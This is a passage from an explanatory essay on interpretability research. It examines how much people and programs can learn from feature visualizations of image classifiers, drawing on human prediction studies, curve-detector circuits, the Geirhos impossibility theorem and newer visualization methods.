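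Without a picture, the best prediction gives "dog" and "car" 50 percent each, for a loss of 1 bit. A reader who can compare the pixels should give 90 percent to "dog" when they match and 90 percent to "car" when they differ. The loss is then 0.152 bits when the answer is right, which happens nine times in ten, and 3.322 bits when it is wrong. The average loss is 0.469 bits, a gain of 0.531 bits over having no picture.

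Suppose a reader can only multiply each pixel's brightness by a fixed weight, add up the results and turn the sum into a probability. The left and right pixels are each bright equally often for dog units and car units, so no choice of weights does better than ignoring the picture, and the gain is zero.

Suppose the software adds a third pixel, which is bright whenever the first two match. The weighted-sum reader can now put all its weight on the third pixel, even though that pixel follows from the other two and so contains no new information in the ordinary sense.

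| Reader | Loss without picture | Loss with picture | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the two pixels | 1 bit | 0.469 bits | 0.531 bits |
| Weighted sum, two pixels | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Weighted sum, third pixel added | 1 bit | 0.469 bits | 0.531 bits |

Xu and colleagues make the same point with decryption, which lets a reader use much more of a message without increasing the mutual information. Similarly, a feature visualization can be worth making even though it holds no more information than the weights. A person can do almost nothing with 8.9 million numbers, but activation maximization may turn a small part of them into something usable. That is the hope behind microscope AI, the proposal to learn about the world by studying what a network has learned. A program that can already run the network may get nothing from the picture that it couldn't compute itself.

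Not every computation produces something useful to learn from. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* with cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. They trained language models to predict the state of a row after 48 steps. The models quickly learned to predict the result under one rule, made no progress under another, and kept improving slowly under a third as they picked up structure. The three rules are about equally simple and take the same amount of computation to run. By analogy, the thousands of optimization steps used to make a picture are a poor guide to how much anyone can learn from it.

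The formula can also overstate how much a picture helps real readers. It assumes that they use the best rule available to them and ignore the picture if it doesn't help, so usable information is never negative. But a reader who mistook matching pixels for the sign of a car unit, and was 90 percent confident each time, would have an average loss of about 3 bits, three times the loss with no picture. Even the best reader does worse with the picture on some units. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of the measure for single cases, which can be negative. In the example above, when a dog unit's pixels happen to differ, the comparing reader's loss is 2.3 bits higher than with no picture.

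### Three questions for each case

We can compare the experiments by asking who reads the picture in each one, what that reader gains over having no picture, and whether the source network is still being used.

The reader might be a person, a program or another network, and two networks can differ from each other as much as a network differs from a person. Li, Wang and colleagues (*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, 2023) built noise-like training images with a method from Ilyas and colleagues and gave them to several kinds of learner. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, a network that learned from labels reached 64.5 percent of the accuracy it got from ordinary images. Features from a diffusion model, which learns without labels by removing noise from images, reached only 14.1 percent of their usual accuracy. Li and colleagues conclude that the noise-like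 features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning and not really useful features. By Xu and colleagues' definition, though, they are useful to one class of readers and nearly useless to another, and there is no further fact about whether they are useful in themselves. It also matters whether people intervened beforehand, for example by choosing the settings or, as Offert and Bell did, by selecting which pictures to discuss.

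The gain depends on what the reader is trying to predict and what the reader already has. A picture might help someone name the pattern that activates a unit most strongly without helping them predict its response to an ordinary photograph, since knowing where a function peaks doesn't in general reveal its values elsewhere. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses a conditional version of the measure, which counts only what a source adds to the information the reader already has. For a feature visualization, that existing information could include the class name, a set of natural examples or the network itself. Part of any gain may also come from the prior, and comparison with a picture made with the same prior from an untrained network would help separate the prior's contribution from that of the trained network.

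Knowledge that appears to come from a synthetic image can come from the source network instead. Bhardwaj and colleagues used their synthetic images to train a student, a new network that learns to imitate the outputs of a trained network, its teacher. The student reached 88.5 percent on real CIFAR-10 photographs. But the teacher was the source network, and it responded to every synthetic image during training, so much of the knowledge may have come from its responses. When the researchers trained the same kind of network on the images without the teacher, it reached 44 percent, far above the 10 percent expected from guessing, so the network did learn something from the images and their class names alone. It is less clear how much of that knowledge came from the source network, because the targets for the images came from its activations on real photographs.

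## What people can do with the pictures

Researchers can measure how much a picture helps people by asking them to make a prediction with and without it. The first such test for units in the middle of a network came in 2020, eleven years after feature visualization was introduced.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested people on channels of GoogLeNet. In each trial, a participant saw two photographs, one that activates a channel very strongly and one that activates it very weakly, and had to pick the strongly activating one. Except in a control condition, the screen also showed nine reference images with very high activations and nine with very low ones. These references were feature visualizations made with the 2017 recipe in some trials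 and natural images in others.

In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly in 82 percent of trials with feature visualizations, 92 percent with natural examples, and about half with no references. By the previous section's measure of usable information, someone who gave 82 percent probability to whatever a participant chose with feature visualizations would gain 0.32 bits per trial over guessing. With natural examples and 92 percent probability, the gain would be 0.60 bits. Participants were also more confident with natural examples, and their correct answers came about 3.7 seconds sooner on average.

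People did learn from the feature visualizations, but they learned more from natural examples. The natural examples may have had an unfair advantage, since the two photographs in the question were also extreme cases from the same dataset. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a unit behaves on natural images, which is fair if the aim is to predict ordinary behavior. Feature visualizations could still be better for other tasks, such as comparing networks or identifying trojans, which are faults deliberately planted in a network. Crowdworkers have also tried to identify trojans from pictures.

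In a second experiment with 23 people, those who already knew about feature visualization, or at least convolutional networks, did no better than the others. It also made little difference whether the channels were chosen at random or because their pictures looked especially easy to read. This eases the worry that published examples are misleading because they were picked for being easy to read. Participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the pictures were, and a few found them exhausting.

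*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) found that units were no easier to understand in larger networks or in networks trained on more images, even though larger networks have more units and can give each feature its own. The study used nearly the same task, with more than 1,900 crowdworkers and 767 units from nine networks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. People scored about 80 percent with natural examples whichever network the units came from, and lower with feature visualizations wherever the researchers compared the two. The feature visualizations of more accurate classifiers seemed, if anything, to help people less.

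The researchers then made the choice slightly harder for two networks, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on the 400 million images, by replacing the photographs that activated a unit most and least with slightly less extreme ones. Accuracy with natural examples dropped sharply for both networks. Accuracy with feature visualizations, which they retested only for ResNet-50, fell close to chance. People who can recognize the photographs that activate a unit most may therefore know little about how it responds to others. But part of the poor result may come from the method used to make the visualizations. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel point out that it was tuned mostly on GoogLeNet, and Fel and colleagues later found that it fails on deeper networks.

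### Answers by elimination

Borowski and colleagues wrote that they were often surprised when participants found the right photograph, and could not explain it. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) partly explain it in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. If the low-activation references show corn, and so does one of the two photographs in the question, a participant can pick the other photograph by grouping the images by subject, without any idea of what the unit responds to.

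To measure this effect, they repeated the task for two of the networks from the 2023 study. They kept the low-activation references but replaced the high-activation ones with photographs from the middle of the ranking, number 25,000 out of 50,000, which give almost no information about the unit. If the task required people to understand the unit, accuracy should have fallen to 50 percent.

The score fell to 60.0 percent for ResNet-50, over 2,480 trials with 62 people. For ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (a newer design that cuts the picture into patches and processes them together), it fell to 53.6 percent, over 1,840 trials with 46 people. Both results are reliably above chance but well below the scores with proper references (83 percent for ResNet-50 and 80 percent for ViT-B/32), so elimination explains some of the original success but not most of it.

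Colin and colleagues subtract each network's baseline from its score. By their figures ResNet-50 is then 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 is 27 points above, which reverses the original ranking. Subtraction is not the only reasonable correction, though. Suppose that people truly understood the unit in a share k of the trials and fell back on elimination in the others, where they were right with probability b. Their accuracy would be

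k + (1 − k)b

Solving for k gives 57.5 percent for ResNet-50 and 56.9 percent for ViT-B/32, which are nearly equal. Under either correction, the data no longer support the claim that ResNet-50 is easier to understand.

This control used natural examples, so it does not show how much elimination helps people who are looking at feature visualizations. The 2020 study has some indirect evidence. In one condition of its second experiment, participants saw a single high-activation image and no low-activation ones, so they could not use elimination. They scored 65 percent with a feature visualization and 73 percent with a natural example. With the full set of eighteen references, the scores were 72 and 91 percent, a gain of 7 points for feature visualizations and 18 for natural examples. This fits the idea that elimination is easier with photographs, where the subject is obvious, although the extra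 images could also help in other ways. Elimination probably inflates the large lead of natural examples in the full task somewhat, but they were ahead even without it.

### Covering part of a photograph

Olah and colleagues argued that optimized images isolate what causes a unit to respond. If people can pick up that information, feature visualizations should be most useful for predicting how a change to an image will affect the unit's response. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tests this prediction.

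The experimenters took a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet channel, made two copies, and covered a 90-by-90-pixel square in each. They placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the channel more. They saw nine high-activation reference images and no low-activation ones, and both copies showed the same scene, so they could not find the answer by grouping images by subject.

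The study gave each of 323 crowdworkers one kind of reference or none. Those who saw feature visualizations were right 68 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for those who saw no references. Workers who saw natural examples, a mixture of both kinds, or natural examples blurred everywhere except at the most important patch were right 66 to 67 percent of the time. Two of the researchers also took the test and did only slightly better than the crowdworkers, so inattention is unlikely to explain the low scores.

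People can beat chance without references because covering the main object in a photograph usually matters more than covering the background. A rule that always kept the main object visible scored 63 percent. Feature visualizations added 8 points to people's score without references, or about 0.07 bits per trial. They had no significant advantage over natural examples, even on a task chosen to suit their supposed strength.

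The result concerns what people learned from the pictures, which may contain causal information that people missed. The test was also crude in places, since a square of fixed size often covers only part of the relevant pattern, or covers something else as well. Scores varied a lot between units. A channel that apparently responded to yellow and black was easy with any kind of reference, while people scored near chance on some other channels whichever kind they saw.

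### Pointing and describing

Because of the elimination problem, Colin and colleagues dropped the choice between two photographs and measured understanding in two other ways. In the first, which they call localizability, a participant studies a feature and then clicks where it should appear in a new photograph. In the second, semanticity, the participant writes a short description of the feature and rates their confidence.

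They applied both to six vision transformers. Two were trained on class labels, like most networks in the earlier studies. The other four were foundation models, which are general-purpose networks trained without such labels. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on pictures alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on pictures with text. Individual neurons in these networks often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers tested sparse autoencoder features instead, choosing those that mattered most to each network's classification of 559 photographs.

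The score for a click depends on a heatmap of where the feature responds in the photograph. A program ranks every pixel by heat and finds the clicked pixel's rank. It then rescales the ranks so that a pixel of average heat scores 0.5, the coldest 0 and the hottest 1. For example, if average heat falls at the 70th percentile of pixels, a click at the 85th percentile is halfway from average to the top and scores 0.75. Random clicks would average 0.4 on this photograph, so 0.5 is a slightly stricter standard than chance.

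The descriptions were scored for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is how well a description fitted the relevant patches of the feature's strongest photographs, as measured by a separate network trained on images and text. Mismatched descriptions had an average plausibility of 0.19. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people. The table gives localizability as a percentage and confidence on a scale from 1 to 5.

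| Network | Training | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Class labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Class labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Pictures and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Pictures alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Pictures and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
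| DINOv2 | Pictures alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the label-trained network of the same size, on localizability, plausibility and agreement. People felt most confident about the features of DINOv2, even though their clicks were least accurate and their descriptions agreed least for that model. Whether a feature visualization seems to make sense is therefore a poor guide to how well people understand the feature.

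The best predictor of a network's scores was how concentrated its features were. People did better with features that respond to one small region than with features spread over the whole picture. Classification accuracy did not predict the scores, but the study included only six networks, so it could have missed any relationship that was not very strong.

Participants saw a feature visualization (made with the method of Fel and colleagues) together with nine natural examples and the matching heatmaps, so the scores measure how well people understood a feature from everything on the screen. To find out what the feature visualization contributed, someone would have to repeat the experiment without it.

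### Ten curve detectors

Crowdworkers in the occlusion study spent roughly four to nine seconds on each trial. A researcher who studies a few units at length can do much more, including reading the weights and running new experiments. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) is a good example of the value of this expert reading. It examines ten GoogLeNet units from one layer that each respond to curves at one orientation.

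The researchers used feature visualization first of all as evidence of what made these units activate. Every image they optimized for the units contained a curve, even when they rewarded differences among the images. Photographs were more ambiguous. Many of those that most strongly activated one unit showed clocks, so someone who saw only those photographs might have taken the unit for a clock detector.

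They used photographs to study the unit's everyday behavior, writing that there is "no substitute" for looking at how a neuron responds to the dataset. Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing their activations, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images, and curves pointing more than 45 degrees away from the unit's preferred direction. They still used the feature visualization to define that preferred direction.

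The labels matched the activations well, but strong activations are rare, and the unit is active at all in only about 11 percent of cases. To judge which cases matter, the researchers weighted each activation by how often it occurs. By that measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 percent of the unit's average output. The researchers attribute the rest to labeling mistakes and to noisy images that activate the unit.

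Feature visualization gave the researchers some evidence that Cammarata had mislabeled photographs. For a given photograph, they multiplied the activation of each unit in the layer below by its weight into the curve detector to get that unit's contribution. They then optimized an image for the whole combination of contributions. This revealed faint curves in many photographs that Cammarata had not labeled as curves. It is a clever use of the technique, but I would not treat it as an independent check. The layer below consists partly of line and curve detectors, so an image built from the ones that feed a curve detector is likely to contain lines and curves whether or not the photograph does.

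Drawn curves gave a cleaner test, since a program can vary their orientation, radius and color one at a time. Simple drawings raised the units' activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above the dataset average, and the drawings that produced the strongest activations resembled the feature visualizations in orientation and curvature. Changes in a curve too small for people to notice could also shift the activation by several standard deviations, which a feature visualization could not have shown because it depicts only what activates a unit most strongly.

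### Writing the weights by hand

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) went on to study how the weights produce this behavior. In his Alignment Newsletter summary, Rohin Shah describes a progression over several layers, in which simple edge filters combine into rough lines, then into lines and early curves, and finally into curve detectors. Each detector has positive weights from the lines that run along its curve. Much of the structure repeats at different angles, and Shah estimates that this reduces what a person has to understand by a factor of about 50.

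Olah then tested this understanding by setting the weights of an artificial version by hand, without looking at the original network, and Cammarata expanded that version for publication. The handmade version has around 50,000 parameters. Its units respond to drawn curves much like the originals do across a range of radii and orientations, but according to Shah, they handle changes in color and texture less well.

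This is far stronger evidence of understanding than picking the right photograph four times out of five, but it is harder to say how much feature visualization contributed. A companion article, *Visualizing Weights* (2021), compares a network to a compiled program and calls the weights "the fundamental thing you want to understand". In Shah's account, the pictures served as names. The researchers used them to identify the units and used the weights to see how those units were connected. A person cannot interpret a weight between two numbered units but can interpret one from a line detector to a curve detector, just as sensible variable names help a programmer read code.

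Gabriel Goh, one of the researchers, had earlier proposed a standard for this kind of work in a comment on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019). Another commenter asked whether a "faithful" account of a network must reproduce its outputs exactly or only capture its important elements. Goh suggested a working definition: the interpretable version should be able to replace the original network "with no impact on final accuracy". This allows rounding weights or deleting those that make no difference, but Goh said the team was not interested in interpretable approximations.

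Goh's standard is harder to meet than matching the original curve detectors on drawn curves. To apply it, one would remove the detectors from GoogLeNet, measure how much accuracy the network loses on photographs, put in the handmade units, and measure how much of the lost accuracy returns. Only a full recovery would count. The handmade units seem to be a very good approximation, but a full recovery seems unlikely given the trouble with color and texture, since curves in photographs vary in both.

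Even a full recovery would not prove that the replacement works the way the original does. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* examines small circuits that researchers extract from language models by deleting everything a task does not seem to need. Some of these circuits performed well but used parts of the model for different purposes than the original did. They also behaved very differently on slightly unfamiliar inputs. Some even did well on a nonsensical task. Goh's standard is therefore more useful for detecting a wrong account than for confirming that an account is right. For the curve detectors, the researchers also read the original weights, which provides separate evidence about the mechanism.

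Later work has supported and extended the account. The ten units left gaps in the orientations they covered, and Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used sparse autoencoders to find additional curve detectors that fill them. These detectors are spread across several neurons, so pictures of individual neurons would not have revealed them. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a circuit in a vision transformer that builds curves out of lines, as GoogLeNet does, although the two networks have quite different designs.

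The drawback is the labor. In a review posted below evhub's article, Daniel Filan doubted that inspecting weights and neurons by hand would scale, and Shah noted that 50,000 parameters is still far fewer than the billions in large language models. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing every unit in GoogLeNet with crowdworkers would cost about $25,000. They released their data partly so that others could find ways to estimate automatically how well people would understand a unit.

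People were needed at nearly every stage of the curve work, from interpreting the pictures to choosing the new weights. But a computer can run the finished weights to detect curves without anyone looking at a picture. Those weights contain knowledge that a person took from one network and put into another.

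## Whether the pictures show how a network handles ordinary images

A visualization of a network's "cat" output should show what in photographs of cats activates that output. If it does, the visualization should produce much the same activations in the network as those photographs. A program can test this by comparing the activations, without anyone looking at the picture.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, ran this test on a standard classifier, and the pictures failed it in most of the network's layers. They also proved that knowing what most activates a unit guarantees nothing useful about its other responses. These two results make the strongest case against treating feature visualizations as stored knowledge. They don't depend on tampering, though the researchers also showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualizations unrelated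 to its ordinary behavior while barely changing its accuracy.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues studied the class outputs of GoogLeNet, because it is clear what those units should respond to. They picked ten classes at random and made ten pictures for each with the 2017 method. They then ran the pictures through the network, along with ImageNet photographs that it had classified correctly, and recorded the activations in each of 138 layers and sublayers.

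To compare two images at one layer, they ranked the layer's activations from weakest to strongest for each image and measured how well the two rankings agreed. This measure, Spearman's rank correlation, is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The largest layer has 802,816 activations, and comparing all 1,000 classes in full would have taken about 1,800 years, so they used only ten classes and a sample of the possible pairs.

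A raw correlation is hard to interpret, because any two photographs produce somewhat similar activations. The researchers therefore rescaled the correlations at each layer:

score = (s_picture − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

Here s_picture is the average similarity between a class's pictures and its photographs, s_same the average between photographs of the same class, and s_different the average between photographs of different classes. A picture scores 1 if it resembles the photographs of its class as much as they resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them only as much as photographs of other classes do. Suppose that in some layer, cat photographs correlate with each other at 0.50 on average and with airplane photographs at 0.40. A cat picture that correlates with cat photographs at 0.42 would then score 0.2.

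Through about the first two thirds of the layers, the scores were close to 0. In those layers, a visualization of the "cat" output was about as similar to a cat photograph as a photograph of an airplane or a pizza was. The scores rose in the last third, though some rise was inevitable because the optimization pushes the final layer toward the chosen class. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

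A mismatch in the earliest layers would matter little, since a picture could have odd colors and textures and still show what the network detects. But Geirhos and colleagues argue that a good picture should match photographs in the middle and later layers, where Olah and colleagues had found units for object parts and more complex concepts.

Ordinary unfamiliarity does not explain why the visualizations fail this test. Geirhos and colleagues tested photographs from two other collections, one with the same classes as ImageNet but harder for standard classifiers, and one with no ImageNet classes. In both collections, photographs of the same class still resembled each other far more than the visualizations resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. The researchers acknowledge that the visualizations might still be much more unfamiliar to the network than any photograph is.

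The scale exaggerates the mismatch in some layers. *Prototype Generation* (Tagade and Rumbelow, 2023) repeated the check and also plotted the raw correlations. The correlations for same-class and different-class photographs were close through most of GoogLeNet and moved apart only near the end. A score of 0 in an early layer therefore means that a cat picture is only slightly less similar to cat photographs than they are to each other. On ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, the mismatch was clearer. Three pictures made with the 2017 method had average correlations of 0.22 to 0.33 with photographs of their own classes, while photographs of unrelated classes averaged 0.41.

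If a picture fails this check, that is good evidence that it doesn't show how the network recognizes a photograph, but much weaker evidence that it contains no knowledge. Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on altered photographs, and it learned about one class from images that looked to people like another. Other researchers have trained new networks on purely synthetic images.

### What the highest point leaves open

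Activation maximization searches for the input at which a function is highest, but functions with the same highest point can be very different everywhere else.

The function f(x) gives a unit's response to image x, with pixel values and responses both scaled between 0 and 1. Geirhos and colleagues assume a perfect visualization, V(f), which consists of the images with the lowest and highest responses and the two response values, f_min and f_max. A decoder D is any rule that turns V(f) into a guess about the unit's response to every other image. The proof puts no restriction on the decoder, so it applies to a person, a program or another network.

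A decoder can always ignore the images and guess the midpoint between f_min and f_max. This guess is never wrong by more than half the range. According to the theorem, no decoder can guarantee anything better. For every decoder D and every function f in certain broad families, the same family contains a function f′ with V(f′) = V(f) and

max over x of |f′(x) − D(V(f′))(x)| ≥ (f_max − f_min)/2

The theorem covers the family of all functions, the "black-box" case where we know nothing about the unit. It also covers piecewise affine functions, which consist of flat or evenly sloping pieces, and monotonic functions, which never change direction. A large enough neural network can reproduce any piecewise affine function exactly, so knowing that the function comes from a neural network doesn't help.

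Two units that take a single grayscale pixel as input show why the theorem holds. Both respond least to black (0) and most to white (1).

| Brightness of the pixel | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response of unit A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Response of unit B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Unit A gives no response to the darker half of the range, while unit B responds fully to anything in the brighter half. Their visualizations are identical, a black pixel with response 0 and a white pixel with response 1, so a decoder has to make the same guess for both. At mid-gray the true responses are 0 and 1, so any single guess is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the units. The decoder also can't determine whether the response to mid-gray is closer to the minimum or the maximum, a limit that Geirhos and colleagues prove as a second theorem. The example doesn't depend on the flat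 stretches, where several inputs tie for the lowest or highest response. If we tilted them slightly, only black would give the lowest response and only white the highest, and the two units' responses to mid-gray would still differ by almost 1.

Stronger assumptions about the function help surprisingly little. If we know that it is convex, meaning that it never bends downward, the error that no decoder can rule out falls from half to a quarter of the range. The visualization reveals the whole function if it is constant or a straight line with a single input, because two points determine a line.

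The theorem may not apply when the visualization uses a suitable prior. The four-pixel unit from earlier was a plain weighted sum. If we had limited its pixels to a fixed range and used no penalty, the best image would have made the first and third pixels as bright as allowed and the fourth as dark as allowed. That image shows the sign of each weight but not its size. With the penalty on extreme values, the best image was the list of weights itself, so a program that knew the unit was a weighted sum could use it to compute the response to any other image. Geirhos and colleagues note this exception, saying that regularization could make such functions predictable.

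### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem is about the worst case in two ways, and both make it less damaging in practice than it first appears.

First, the theorem counts only the decoder's largest error on any input. Averaged over all brightness levels, the midpoint guess is wrong by 0.375 for either unit in the table. A decoder that draws a straight line between the two known points is wrong by only 0.25 on average for both units, so the visualization has reduced the average error here without reducing the largest error, which is still 0.5. Usable information, as Xu and colleagues define it, is also an average, so a picture can contain plenty of it even though the theorem holds.

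Second, the theorem proves only that a misleading function exists, and training might rarely produce one. If nearly all the units in trained networks behaved like unit A, a decoder that always guessed A would do well. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are simple functions, which training could easily learn. They leave open how often training learns such functions, because answering that would require a much better theory of what networks learn from realistic data.

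This also explains how participants in the study by Borowski and colleagues could do much better than chance with feature visualizations. The theorem allows that result as long as the same people would do badly on some other units. Geirhos and colleagues add that nobody can know in advance which kind of unit a given picture comes from. That is true of a single picture, but researchers can test a decoder on a random sample of a network's units, and a high success rate would be a good reason to expect similar success on the rest.

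Geirhos and colleagues expect their impossibility results to extend to natural examples (sets of strongly activating photographs), because two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and still differ sharply nearby. Yet the participants in that study did even better with natural examples, at least when the question involved extreme photographs. A set of images can therefore be informative about trained networks even without a guarantee.

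If simpler functions are easier to predict from their peaks, people should find simpler units easier to understand. Using human scores collected by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 GoogLeNet units. They started from photographs that strongly activate a unit, optimized them further, and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction from step to step. People did better on units whose gradient turned less in the first few steps, with a correlation of −0.36. But a second measure of simplicity, how far the whole path strayed from a straight line, was unrelated to the scores. The researchers call the evidence preliminary.

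The theorem also assumes only one maximum and one minimum, while Olah and colleagues optimized several images for their dog-fur channel. More images would help in the one-pixel example, since also knowing the response to mid-gray would distinguish unit A from unit B. But other pairs of functions would agree at all three points and differ between them. To infer the responses to nearby images, we need a limit on how quickly the response can change. Geirhos and colleagues found that such a limit gives a guarantee only if it is low, and adversarial examples suggest that it is not low for ordinary classifiers.

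Varied feature visualizations also share the weakness of all showing very high activations, which can lie far outside the range that photographs produce. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) describes an image optimized for the face-selective area in a model that predicts brain activity. The image drove this area about four times as hard as a portrait photograph did. The researchers caution that this doesn't mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense.

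Timing can also make a feature's strongest visualization unrepresentative of its ordinary behavior. A diffusion model produces an image over many time steps, and *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* tracks how often each feature is among the most active at each step. For one feature, the strongest visualization came from a period when the feature was active less often. A person or program that saw only that picture would learn about a less common use of the feature.

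### Pictures that pass the check

Geirhos and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new visualization method run their layer-by-layer check on it. Tagade and Rumbelow ran the check on their own method, Prototype Generation, which makes pictures for class outputs.

Their method first adjusts the starting noise until the network gives every class roughly the same probability. It then optimizes the pixels directly instead of through a Fourier parameterization. It penalizes differences between neighboring pixels and applies much larger random transformations than the 2017 recipe, at each step rescaling the image by up to 30 percent, rotating it by up to 180 degrees and shifting it by up to half its width. The researchers chose these settings by trying 125 combinations and keeping the one whose goldfish picture produced the most photograph-like activations.

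They tested the method on eleven classes. For each class, they averaged the activations of 100 photographs and compared the activations of individual images with that average. The table gives the correlations, averaged over all layers.

| Image compared with the class average | GoogLeNet | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Picture made by Prototype Generation | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Photograph of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
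| Photograph of another class | 0.40 | 0.41 |

The GoogLeNet averages correspond to a score of about 1.6 on Geirhos and colleagues' scale. By this measure, the pictures are more typical of their class than real photographs are. This was true in about two thirds of GoogLeNet's layers.

The comparison with an average may be part of the explanation. Averaging removes details specific to each photograph, such as its background or the animal's pose, so a generic picture has an advantage over any real photograph. Geirhos and colleagues compared individual images with each other, which gives generic pictures less of an advantage. The researchers who used the average also chose their settings with the same measure they used to report success, although goldfish was not one of the eleven test classes. Still, their results show that the failure of the 2017 recipe does not extend to activation maximization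 in general.

A picture that passes the check can still be misleading. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds only to grass, in a network trained on photographs where every cow stands on grass. A realistic picture of a cow in a field would pass, and a viewer would probably conclude that the unit detects cows. Tagade and Rumbelow also do not address deliberate manipulation, and *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) warns that their method may be hard to use for finding trojans at scale.

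Tagade and Rumbelow then tested whether their pictures could predict mistakes on new photographs. ResNet-18's picture for "academic gown" contained a light-skinned face, so they predicted that the network would do worse on darker-skinned people in gowns. They collected 50 photographs of each group from the internet. The network was right 72.5 percent of the time for lighter-skinned people and 60 percent for darker-skinned people. A difference this large could easily arise by chance in groups of that size, but they also found that lighter-skinned people were overrepresented in the training photographs for this class.

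The face was much fainter in the picture for "mortarboard", the flat cap worn at graduations. Tagade and Rumbelow therefore predicted that the network would often mistake a mortarboard for a gown if a face was visible. Accuracy was 92.3 percent on mortarboards without faces and 70.5 percent on mortarboards with them, a larger difference, though they don't give the number of photographs. Both predictions were about ordinary photographs, and according to the theorem, nobody can guarantee predictions of that kind. People made them by comparing pictures and deciding what was worth testing.

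*Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a real photograph instead. The program alters it to raise the chosen unit's activation, while a penalty keeps the activations in an early layer close to those of the original. In a version of the same check, the altered photographs followed their class's path through the network more closely than natural photographs did on average. Without the penalty, the activations became less like those of natural images and more like those of ordinary feature visualizations.

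The photograph and the penalty both favor natural activations, which probably explains much of the success here. The method can also add things the network did not find in the original. When the researchers altered a photograph of an iguana to raise the output for "school bus", the picture changed substantially, even though "school bus" was among the outputs the original photograph suppressed most. They therefore combine the picture with a map of which parts of the original mattered to the unit, and hide changes to the other parts.

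### Pictures that other networks recognize

The other two main replies aim for more natural pictures, and their main results don't include the layer-by-layer check. The first is MACO, short for "magnitude constrained optimization", the method Fel and colleagues developed for deeper networks. They found that the 2017 recipe gave the pictures for a vision transformer far too much fine detail compared with photographs. A Fourier description of an image gives each wave a strength and a position, and people recognize objects mainly from the positions. MACO therefore fixes the strengths at their average in natural images and optimizes only the positions:

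x = F⁻¹(r e^(iφ))

where r is the fixed list of strengths, φ is the list of positions to be optimized, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels.

Fel and colleagues measured the distance, in the network's intermediate layers, between each picture and photographs of its class. Compared with the 2017 recipe, MACO reduced this distance by 19 to 40 percent, depending on the network. This is close to what Geirhos and colleagues wanted to know, but we can't tell whether the pictures would pass the Geirhos check without the distance for photographs of other classes. A standard measure of how closely a set of generated images resembles real ones improved by only 2 to 8 percent.

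Fel and colleagues also repeated the task with partly covered photographs, using 174 people and three networks. MACO helped people significantly more than the 2017 recipe did, and the study detected no advantage from seeing the 2017 recipe's pictures over seeing none. But they warn that a realistic picture is not necessarily a good explanation. If a network relies on something that rarely appears in photographs, a faithful picture might have to look unnatural. In their tests, removing the random crops and noise more than doubled the activation but made the pictures less like photographs. MACO is still in use. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), for example, uses it to visualize the neurons that contributed to a classifier's decision.

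The most relevant test for the dispute about machine readers used six other classifiers to label the pictures. They put 82 to 97 percent of MACO's pictures from one network, ResNetV2, in the intended class, compared with 20 to 64 percent for the 2017 recipe. MACO's fixed strengths are averages over many natural images and are the same for every class, so the class information must have come from the network that produced the pictures.

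Görgün and colleagues got much worse results from MACO than from VITAL, their method for matching the activations of real photographs. They showed each picture to the network it came from and to CLIP, which was trained on pictures and text. The table gives the percentage of pictures from ResNet-50 that each network classified correctly.

| Method | Recognized by ResNet-50 | Recognized by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
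| 2017 recipe | 21.3 | 6.7 |
| MACO | 29.4 | 12.9 |
| DeepInversion | 100.0 | 29.9 |
| VITAL | 99.9 | 66.6 |
| Real photographs | not reported | 69.1 |

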